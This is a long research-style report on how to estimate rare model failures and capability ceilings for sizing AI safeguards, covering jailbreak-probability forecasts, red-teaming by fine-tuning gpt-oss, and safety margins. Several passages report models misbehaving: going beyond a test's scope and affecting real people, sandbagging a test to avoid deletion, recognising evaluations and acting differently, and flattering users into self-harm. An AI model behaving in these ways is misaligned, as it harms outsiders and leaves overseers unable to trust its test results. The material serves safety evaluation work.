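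| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | −0.31 | 0.26 |

For this line, *a* is −5.68 and *b* is −15.58. With the misprinted sign, the formula gives a probability of 0.97 at 100 queries, although the line was drawn through 0.001 at that point.

The tester fits the line to the ten highest scores in one test. With 1,000 queries, the highest score is paired with a share of 1 in 1,000, the next with 2 in 1,000, and the tenth with 10 in 1,000. The tester leaves out the other 990 scores because they are of little use for predicting extreme ones, just as river levels on ordinary days are of little use for predicting floods. This also saves money, since the tester can stop sampling a query once it clearly won't reach the top ten.

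The same line also gives the frequency of very dangerous queries. In the example, about one query in 47 million has an elicitation probability above one half. The forecast for the top query is a typical value that the actual maximum can exceed, just as water can rise above the 100-year level during a wall's century of use. A developer who wants only a 10% chance that the maximum exceeds the forecast has to read the line at about 9.5 times as many queries. For 100,000 queries, that raises the forecast from 0.13 to 0.25.

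### How the forecasts turned out

To check the method, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude without trained refusals to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the real value. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the sample, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p.

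| Quantity forecast | Average error of the straight line, in powers of ten | Average error of the log-normal baseline, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the top query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad output if users send each query once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50, but the errors were uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the top-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. The other 28% must therefore have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error stayed below 0.02.

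The direction of the errors matters more for a safeguard. The straight line underestimated 34% of the time, while the baseline underestimated 72% of the time and often by more. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the straight line's average error by 0.68 powers of ten and the baseline's by 0.08. This is presumably because the straight line is fitted to the ten highest scores, which lie deeper in the tail when the test is longer, while the baseline's bell curve mostly follows the ordinary queries however many there are.

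These results rely on the shortcut with one fixed sentence. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers, 100 or more per query, and looked for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. Their forecasts of the top query were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when they used the highest probability in the test as the forecast. The method also worked when nobody was attacking the model. With 100,000 different sets of instructions for an AI assistant, the average error in forecasting the highest chance of choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

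In every experiment the larger set of queries was at most about a thousand times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The worked example suggests more caution. If the top query among the first 100 had measured 0.002 instead of 0.001, the line would forecast that one query in 2 billion has a probability above one half, instead of one in 47 million. A company with a billion queries a day would then expect one such query every two days instead of 21 a day. Ten scores from a single test can easily vary that much, and the published method gives no interval around its forecast.

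The experiments also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Attackers change their queries when they learn what works, and anyone who steals the weights can train the model further. A forecast based on earlier queries doesn't account for either change.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Models that look safe on one answer per query often fail when the same query is repeated. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, worded plainly and without trickery, and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five openly available models. An automated judge marked the answers.

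| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when the model gives its single likeliest reply | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the middle column. With few samples per request, Llama answered fewer of the requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. A developer who chose between them on a conventional test could pick the one that is worse against a persistent user.

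The judge's mistakes also accumulate over 10,000 tries. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark 63% of the requests as failures even for a perfect model. If the judge made such mistakes equally often for every model, Olmo's result means they could account for at most 17.9% of requests in each row, so most of Llama's 74% would remain. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges of this kind can make mistakes.

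Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes too much computation for routine use. *Importance sampling*, an old statistical technique for rare events, needs fewer samples. The tester samples from a different distribution in which harmful answers are common, then weights each answer to correct for the change. A harmful answer gets a weight of P/R, where *P* is the model's own probability of giving that answer and *R* is its probability under the substitute distribution. Harmless answers count as 0. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the model's own chance of giving a harmful answer.

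Suppose the model gives one specific bad answer with probability 0.0001, and a substitute gives it with probability 0.5. In 1,000 samples from the substitute, about 500 are that answer. Each gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 3% of its value. Plain sampling would need ten million answers for the same precision, and 1,000 plain samples would contain no bad answer about 90% of the time.

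The gains are much smaller in practice, because a model can word harmful answers in many different ways, and the substitute produces some of them too often and others too rarely. Angell and colleagues used deliberately less safe copies of the models as substitutes and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling requires. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method worked for flattery and invented facts as well as for harmful requests.

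The estimate is unbiased only if the substitute can produce every harmful answer that the model can. The estimate omits any kind of answer the substitute never produces, and the tester cannot detect the omission from the result. The tester also needs the model's weights, so outside evaluators who can only send queries cannot use this version. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) adds that building the substitute requires samples that already show the behaviour.

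A more efficient measurement let Angell and colleagues test how much wording matters. They had another AI model write 25 neutral rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording. An elicitation probability therefore applies only to the exact wording tested, and a low estimate for one wording gives little assurance about others.

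Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they describe splitting the rewordings at random, which would have put versions of nearly every request in both parts. The test would then have been closer to predicting new wordings of familiar requests than new requests.

### Why comparisons of tails failed

Zhou had much less success with extreme-value methods on language models. Zhou asked whether the tail index could reveal differences between models with similar averages. Four open models each completed up to 30,000 text prompts, and a classifier rated each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1.

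The 0.28 difference that nearly vanished with more data came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition. The pilot compared one model with a copy whose inputs had random noise added.

Even with all 30,000 prompts, the fitted indices for the four models were between 0.9 and 1.2. An index of 1 or more implies a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite, which is impossible for a rating that cannot exceed 1. The ratings just above the threshold spread out as a heavy tail would, because typical ratings were around 0.003 and a few were close to 1. Zhou then converted each rating *s* to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, and refitted the top 1%. The new indices were between −0.18 and 0, which indicates a light tail. A goodness-of-fit test had rejected the original fit for three of the four models, so an analyst who ran it would have been warned.

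Finally, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds. One pair showed a clear difference of 0.14 at one threshold, but the difference did not hold at the neighbouring thresholds. An analyst who had tried only that threshold could have published it. The overall negative result is also weak evidence, because only one pair was similar enough in other respects for a fair comparison, and because Zhou's procedure would detect a true difference of 0.10, the smallest Zhou considered worth reporting, less than half the time.

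The forecasts that Jones and colleagues made avoid some of these problems. Their score removes the ceiling at 1 before they fit a tail. They also assume that the tail index is zero, so they don't need the thousands of exceedances required to estimate it. This assumption makes the forecast steadier but may bias it, and the same was true when hydrologists fixed the index for Venezuelan rain. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts against 90,000 real queries, and the forecasts were usually close enough to be useful. No such check exists for a billion queries. A developer can reasonably use the method to decide which behaviours need a larger test, or to raise an alarm, but a low forecast is poor grounds for weakening a safeguard.

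### Failures the test never met

Schwarzer and Niekum found that, for nearly any realistic test size, fitting a line to the ten highest scores gives a forecast that is too high on average, even when the tail is exactly exponential. This error is on the safe side and is consistent with the finding that only 34% of the forecasts were too low. Tails lighter than exponential raise the forecast further, while heavier ones lower it.

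The danger is that a test misses a rare type of query that fails far more often than the rest. Suppose that 1.5 queries in 1,000 are of this type. A test of 100 queries then contains none of them about 86% of the time, while a deployment of 2,000 queries contains at least one about 95% of the time. A line fitted to a test without them describes only the ordinary queries and can greatly underestimate the risk in deployment. Rare summer storms on the Ahr pose the same problem for flood estimates, although a developer can retrain a model.

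Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained models to fail more predictably. At each step, their program randomly splits a large pool of queries into a small test set and a larger deployment set. It uses the test set to forecast the worst scores in the deployment set, then adjusts the model to reduce the gap between the forecast and actual scores. A model could close the gap by failing more often on ordinary queries, so the program blocks any adjustment that would raise the risk on a query. A further penalty keeps the model's other behaviour close to the original.

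One experiment gave a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) a secret password to protect. Most of the queries were moderately difficult attempts to extract it, and a few were much more effective. The new training reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst query by a factor of about 60 on passwords not used in training. Ordinary safety training on the same queries and a simple correction to the forecasts each reduced it by a factor of less than 20. The new training cut leaks about as much as ordinary safety training did, but changed the model's other behaviour over a hundred times less.

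In the other experiment, a program steered through a small grid with occasional traps. The new training improved the forecasts 14 times, and ordinary training improved them 15 times. The new training did better only after a further correction to the forecasts, with an improvement of 52 times against 26 for ordinary training.

Both experiments were small, and Schwarzer and Niekum constructed the rare type of failure themselves. A trial with a larger language model (8 billion parameters) showed the same pattern with smaller gains. The attacks on the held-out passwords were of the same kinds as in training. A developer who wants to use the forecast as evidence would also have to show that it holds for kinds of attack not used in training.

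### Estimating the risk from the inside

The methods described so far need queries on which the model at least comes close to failing. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed instead studying the model's internal calculations to work out how often the conditions for a failure would coincide. The Center, a non-profit research group, was concerned about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so that people hired to attack it never find an input that makes it fail.

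In one illustration, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are large at the same time. If each is large one time in 100 and they vary independently, the chance that all 20 are large is 1 in 10^40, far too small for a test to measure. But if one unusual kind of request made all 20 large together, and one request in a million were of that kind, the chance would be at least one in a million. Most of the difficulty is in finding such correlations inside a network with billions of parameters.

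Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on models with one, two and four layers. The harmless rare event they chose was the model ranking one particular word fragment as the most likely to come next. They used more than four billion runs for each kind of input to find the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method used only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, this time with a search for inputs that trigger the event, did best, followed by extrapolation from the model's internal activations. Both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the internal approach because the search fails whenever triggering inputs are too hard to find.

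The ranking depended partly on how they scored the methods. They first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without that adjustment. The search for inputs often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero, while the activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate.

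Parulekar and Liu also proposed a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. This method usually did better than the older activation method when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they usually do for someone sizing a safeguard against a catastrophe, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

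The Center's researchers later developed a method that uses no samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied it to simple networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. The method starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how the network transforms it. For networks with four layers of 256 units, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 ordinary runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

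These networks had random weights, however. Training gives a network structure that the method does not account for, and Wu and colleagues expect handling it will probably require a record of how training shaped the weights. They hope eventually to train models directly against such estimates, so that a model could learn to avoid a disaster that never occurred in its training.

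## Measuring the most a model can do

A forecast from a sample of queries assumes that later queries will resemble the sample. The *capability ceiling* is the most a model could do under the best elicitation anyone will apply to it, and ordinary use rarely comes near it. People might ask a chatbot a billion everyday questions without ever connecting it to hacking tools, letting it work on one problem for days or retraining it on past break-ins. A developer could read any number of the answers and learn almost nothing about what the model would do under those conditions. The Ahr's winter floods were a poor guide to its summer floods for a similar reason, but summer storms occur naturally, whereas evaluators have to create the extreme conditions deliberately.

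They have four main ways to do this:

| Method | What the evaluator does | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Switches off filters and trains the model to comply | A model without safeguards, which can do damage during the test | Skills that need tools or long effort |
| Adding tools | Gives the model a browser, a terminal or a *scaffold*, a program that organises its work | Skilled engineers' time | Better tools that somebody builds later |
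| More computing and attempts | Raises the token allowance or runs the task again | Money, in amounts that grow steeply for hard tasks | Tasks just beyond the largest budget |
| Training on the task | Rewards the model for succeeding at similar tasks | Expert examples and computing | Skills for which nobody has examples |

### Testing without safeguards

In the summer of 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the filters that Anthropic applies to its generally available models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber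 tests. This protects outsiders but removes a tool that real attackers have, so the tests may now reveal less of what a model can do.

A model may still refuse tasks after its safeguards are switched off. AISI also tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, on escaping from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The model refused in 64% of the episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. AISI left these episodes out of the success rate, and counting them as failures would have cut the rate by almost two-thirds. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating a ceiling, because an attacker may find a way past the refusals.

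### The same model at 70% and at 100%

The setup around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives a model interactive puzzles without telling it the rules or the goal. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. An adapted setup preserves its reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. The adapted run also cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000, presumably because the model didn't have to work things out again. In November 2026 its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard setup. With the adapter it scored 100%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

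The setup can also change which model looks stronger. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model scored 7.8% in the official setup, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The OpenAI model scored 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI offers to its customers.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that are open to every customer, but rejects setups built for the particular test. This rule is sensible for a contest between models, but it excludes too much for sizing a safeguard, because an attacker can build a setup for one particular attack. A developer who wants to know how much a safeguard must withstand should test the model with the best setup the named attacker could build, even if it would be unfair in a contest.

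Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an earlier large gap of this kind. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw in software. When a different team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could retry. They add that other improvements made after training had let models perform at the level of much larger ones.

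Scaffolds may matter less for newer models. In late 2024 the best ones raised average success on a standard software engineering test by almost 40%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By late 2025 this gain seemed to be shrinking, but AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, scaffold builders hadn't yet caught up with the newest models, or the test had become too easy to show a difference. The ARC-AGI-3 results from 2026 show that a setup can still make a large difference on some tasks.

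### What a larger budget buys

Extra computing is the easiest of the four methods for an attacker to copy, because it requires no technical skill, only a larger budget. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attempted the 32-step network attack and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

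AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the comparison to other tasks and recommends reporting a curve of performance against budget instead of a single score. In one set of cyber challenges, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some of these tasks needed as many as 50 million. A tester who stopped at 5 million would have recorded all of them as tasks the models couldn't do. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tests by about 25%.

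A low token budget reduces measured performance most on long tasks. In cybersecurity and software engineering, the number of tokens a model needs grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between roughly 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed AISI's 20-hour network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

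A larger token budget raises AISI's estimate of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. If the length doubled every 4.7 months on the smaller budget, as AISI had estimated, it would double about every three months on the larger one.

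AISI explains that it kept the budget small because, without the cap, the models solve so many of the tasks that nobody can calculate a time horizon, as evaluators call this length. With the cap, evaluators can calculate time horizons and compare one model with the next, but the results understate what each model can do.

These figures also bear on whether the load on a safeguard has a heavy tail. Suppose that attackers with ten times the budget are ten times rarer. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raises the success rate on a set of cyber tasks by about the same number of percentage points. If the developer's concern is how many of those tasks an attacker can complete, each tenfold rarer kind of attacker completes about the same number of additional tasks, which gives an exponential tail until the attacker has solved them all. If the concern is the longest task an attacker can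 complete, the rise from 2 hours to 14 for twenty times the tokens implies that ten times the tokens allows tasks about 4.5 times as long. The tail is then a power law with an exponent of about 1.5, or a tail index ξ (the inverse of the exponent) of about 0.65. That estimate rests on two budgets and one kind of task, so it shows that a heavy tail is plausible but not how heavy it is.

More tokens don't help on every task. On a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit. Biology advice is harder to check without a laboratory, so a developer might reasonably spend more of the elicitation budget on compute when testing cybersecurity and more on expert help when testing biology.

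Testing also takes more compute as the token budget rises. Ten attempts at each of 78 tasks take about 2 billion tokens at the smaller allowance and 39 billion at the larger one. If each doubling adds five percentage points, raising a success rate from 40% to 60% takes sixteen times as many tokens. AISI is therefore looking for the smallest budget beyond which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks, and for ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at small ones.

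### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The most thorough public attempt to find a model's maximum capability involved gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and change them. OpenAI couldn't monitor people who downloaded the models, close their accounts or withdraw the models. Other developers had tested open models mostly by how often they refused unsafe requests, which measures only the version as released.

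For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's researchers played the attacker themselves. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of roughly a million dollars or more. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on it. The researchers used the larger of the two gpt-oss models and OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model tries tasks many times and gets a reward for success.

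The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate on them close to zero without hurting its performance on a general science test. They then trained it separately in biology and in cybersecurity.

For biology, the researchers taught gpt-oss to use a web browser while it reasoned, and gave it questions from public and internal sets. Early experiments had shown that it was weakest, compared with experts, at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. So they had o3, another OpenAI model, insert errors into existing protocols, then trained gpt-oss to find them. They compared the trained model with a version of o3 without refusals and with three other open models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

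| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

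On the long answers, human experts scored about 20%. The released model scored about zero because it refused, and the retrained model scored higher than the experts. On finding errors in protocols, the benchmark was the 80th-percentile expert score, 54%. The model stayed below that even after the training aimed at this weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on these tests and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

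For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and gave it a terminal with hacking tools. They also let it browse the web, with sites that contained solutions blocked. Training raised its scores on professional challenges only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance, and they stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising idea.

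The researchers also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful attempts and choose the best of several possible next steps. None of these additions added more than four percentage points. They estimated from the curve of success against retries that reaching 75% on the professional set would take 367 attempts per challenge. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention doing so on a live system.

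OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices enough help to create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do in biology, without advancing the frontier much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The comparison with open rivals has a known bias. The researchers didn't retrain the rivals, so they measured the ceiling of gpt-oss and something lower for the others. This overstates what gpt-oss adds, which is the cautious direction for that question, since a retrained DeepSeek R1 would have narrowed the gap. But it also makes open models as a group look less dangerous than they were, and a developer who wants to know what attackers can already do needs an accurate measure of those models' ceiling. Wallace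 and colleagues also acknowledge that small additions can compound from one release to the next.

The study supported release much better than a refusal rate would have, but it tested only what one team could achieve with 2025 methods. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that restoring the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might have helped. Anyone who downloaded the weights can keep trying better methods for years.

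Comparing a new model with o3 is also no longer a strong argument for releasing it. In November 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol met its High threshold in biology and its stricter "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill. If that gap holds, open models of similar ability could arrive during 2027.

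Worst-case retraining is not yet a standard test among developers of open models. In July 2026, almost a year after the release of gpt-oss, Bengio and colleagues still listed it among the research priorities for open models. By then several developers could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse for their models, and others were close to releasing similarly capable models with open weights.

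### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A success in a test proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed on another attempt or with different tools, a larger budget or other testers. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have seen the model's best performance. Bengio and colleagues agree, and add that no established method gives high-confidence estimates of a model's worst case.

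This limit is harder to overcome than the one on testing for rare failures. A thousand queries without a failure put an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate if the tester drew them at random from the queries users will send. No tester can draw at random from all the ways people will ever think of to use a model. The four methods that each added little to gpt-oss in cybersecurity are therefore some evidence of a ceiling, but they provide no confidence level. One team also did all four with similar tools, whereas the GPT-4 Turbo result came from a different team with a different idea.

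AISI says that it may underestimate capability ceilings because it often can't retrain the models it tests, doesn't use the maximum computing power and doesn't always build a scaffold for the task. A criminal who downloads an open model can retrain it, and only a lack of money or skill would limit their computing power and scaffolding.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators only have to get more out of a model than attackers can, so safeguards against human misuse don't require finding the most the model can do. Developers have advantages over attackers, such as versions without refusals and the ability to train the model further. These may well let a company outdo an amateur, though probably not a state. The advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights, so a safety argument that relies on it also depends on keeping the weights secure. The reasoning also fails when the concern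 is the model's own behavior, because the model might use its abilities better than any tester can.

Testers miss some harmful behaviour because they aren't looking for it. In April 2025 OpenAI's tests did not detect that an update to GPT-4o had made the model excessively flattering. The updated model then affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies they reviewed scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified.

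### Models that recognise the test

All four elicitation methods rely on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere, but models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that in tests by AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It mentioned this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a tester who relied on the model to say so would have missed nearly all of it.

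AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, covers newer models. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. It may not have acted on that possibility, and the figure alone doesn't show how much the results would have changed if the model had thought the situation was real.

Anthropic researchers examined the model's internal workings during behavioural audits and scored from 1 to 10 how far awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour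 look better or worse.

In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it knows that somebody is watching. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for ranking models, but not for estimating how often a given model would misbehave.

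A model that recognises a test can hold back, but it can't fake an ability it lacks. If it builds a working exploit, a developer can rely on that result when sizing a safeguard, whatever the model believed about the test. Test awareness casts doubt only on failures and clean records. The more often a model recognises tests, the less a developer can conclude when it fails one.

Bengio and colleagues suggest removing cues that reveal a test, designing tests that are harder to game and monitoring models for suspicious behaviour during testing. These measures have to keep improving, because newer models may easily detect that a test environment is artificial even when earlier models did not.

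### What training can and cannot recover

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance in a test. In December 2025 AISI reported that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that it had no evidence of a model trying it spontaneously. IAPS describes a later concern, in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, without being told to preserve itself.

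Further training is the most direct remedy. If the model is rewarded only for correct answers, it loses the reward by holding back, so the training should push it towards its real ability. But the training has to be on the right tasks. In a study summarised in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025*, researchers used models that hid an ability behind a password. Training the models not to refuse didn't bring the ability back, and neither did training them on other tasks on which they weren't underperforming. According to the summary, the use of a password may make the experiment a poor guide to models that sandbag of their own accord, which could be harder to catch, or easier if they reason openly about their plan.

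The result matters for the gpt-oss method. Its first stage trained the model to comply, which removed open refusals but might not, by itself, have exposed a model that agreed to help and then did the work badly. The later training on biology and hacking tasks was a better check, but only for skills close to the ones it covered.

A model's score may rise after training because the training uncovered a hidden ability or taught a new one. The difference matters for judging the model's honesty, but for sizing a safeguard it matters more whether the attacker could do the same training. If the attacker has the weights, the score after training is the relevant one in either case. If the attacker can only send queries to a closed model, the safeguard doesn't need to cover a newly taught skill, but it may need to cover a hidden one, because the right prompt could bring it out.

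Training cannot recover a concealed skill when nobody can supply examples or recognise success. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of finding security flaws. Testers can train a model on known kinds of flaw to recover any concealed skill at finding them. They would have nothing to train it on for a kind of flaw that no human has discovered, so if the model could find such flaws but did not report them, testers could not tell that it had the skill.

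## Adding a margin for capability that arrives after the test

A test shows what one team could get a model to do on one day, but the safeguard has to hold until the next test. Developers therefore leave a *safety margin*, a gap between the estimated load and the level at which the safeguard would fail or a stronger one would become necessary. The load on an AI safeguard can double within months, so the size of the margin depends on how long it has to last.

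### The three allowances in the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can follow it to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with margins. Companies that sign the Code define tiers of capability for each major risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. When they judge whether the risk is acceptable, their margin has to allow for three things:

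- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because of under-elicitation.
- The safeguards may work less well than expected, because people get round them, switch them off or subvert them.

The Code gives no figure for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate" for the risk. But companies must describe the margin to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold, so officials can at least ask how a company arrived at it.

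### A worked margin in months

Suppose a developer tests a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, finds that it can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and plans the next full test for six months later. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so the developer can express each allowance in months of progress.

The margin for gains after the test is six months of progress on the trend, which makes the tasks 2.4 times as long. This is cautious for an unchanged model, because much of the trend comes from new models, which should get their own tests. But even an unchanged model needs some margin, because users will find better tools and the developer will ship small updates.

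*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) gives a plausible size for errors in the test. METR rates each task by how long skilled people take to finish it, which varies from person to person. A systematic error as large as that variation would make the estimated task length too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or 5.6 months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the pace of progress is better known than the level of capability.

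If somebody finds a circumvention trick that halves the maximum length of attack the safeguard can stop, the margin shrinks by one doubling, or 4.7 months.

| Allowance | Factor in task length | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gained before the next test | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| Error in the test | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Circumvention of the safeguard | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| All three together | 11 | 16.3 |

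The developer measured one-hour tasks but should build for a model that completes 11-hour ones.

This total assumes that both errors reach their full size together. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and each figure is a limit that the real error exceeds one time in twenty, both will seldom be large at once. Their combined limit is then the square root of 5.6² + 4.7², or 7.3 months, instead of 10.3. The six months of progress still count in full because they are an expected gain, not an error.

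| How the two errors are related | Total margin in months | Task length to design for |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 13.3 | 7 hours |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 14.9 | 9 hours |
| Always move together | 16.3 | 11 hours |

Errors in the two tests are likely to be correlated, because the same weakness can affect both. If one team measures the model and attacks the safeguard, both tests will miss any method the team doesn't know. A model that recognises tests may also hold back its skills in one and behave well towards the safeguard in the other. Unless different people run the two tests with different methods, the developer should add the allowances in full.

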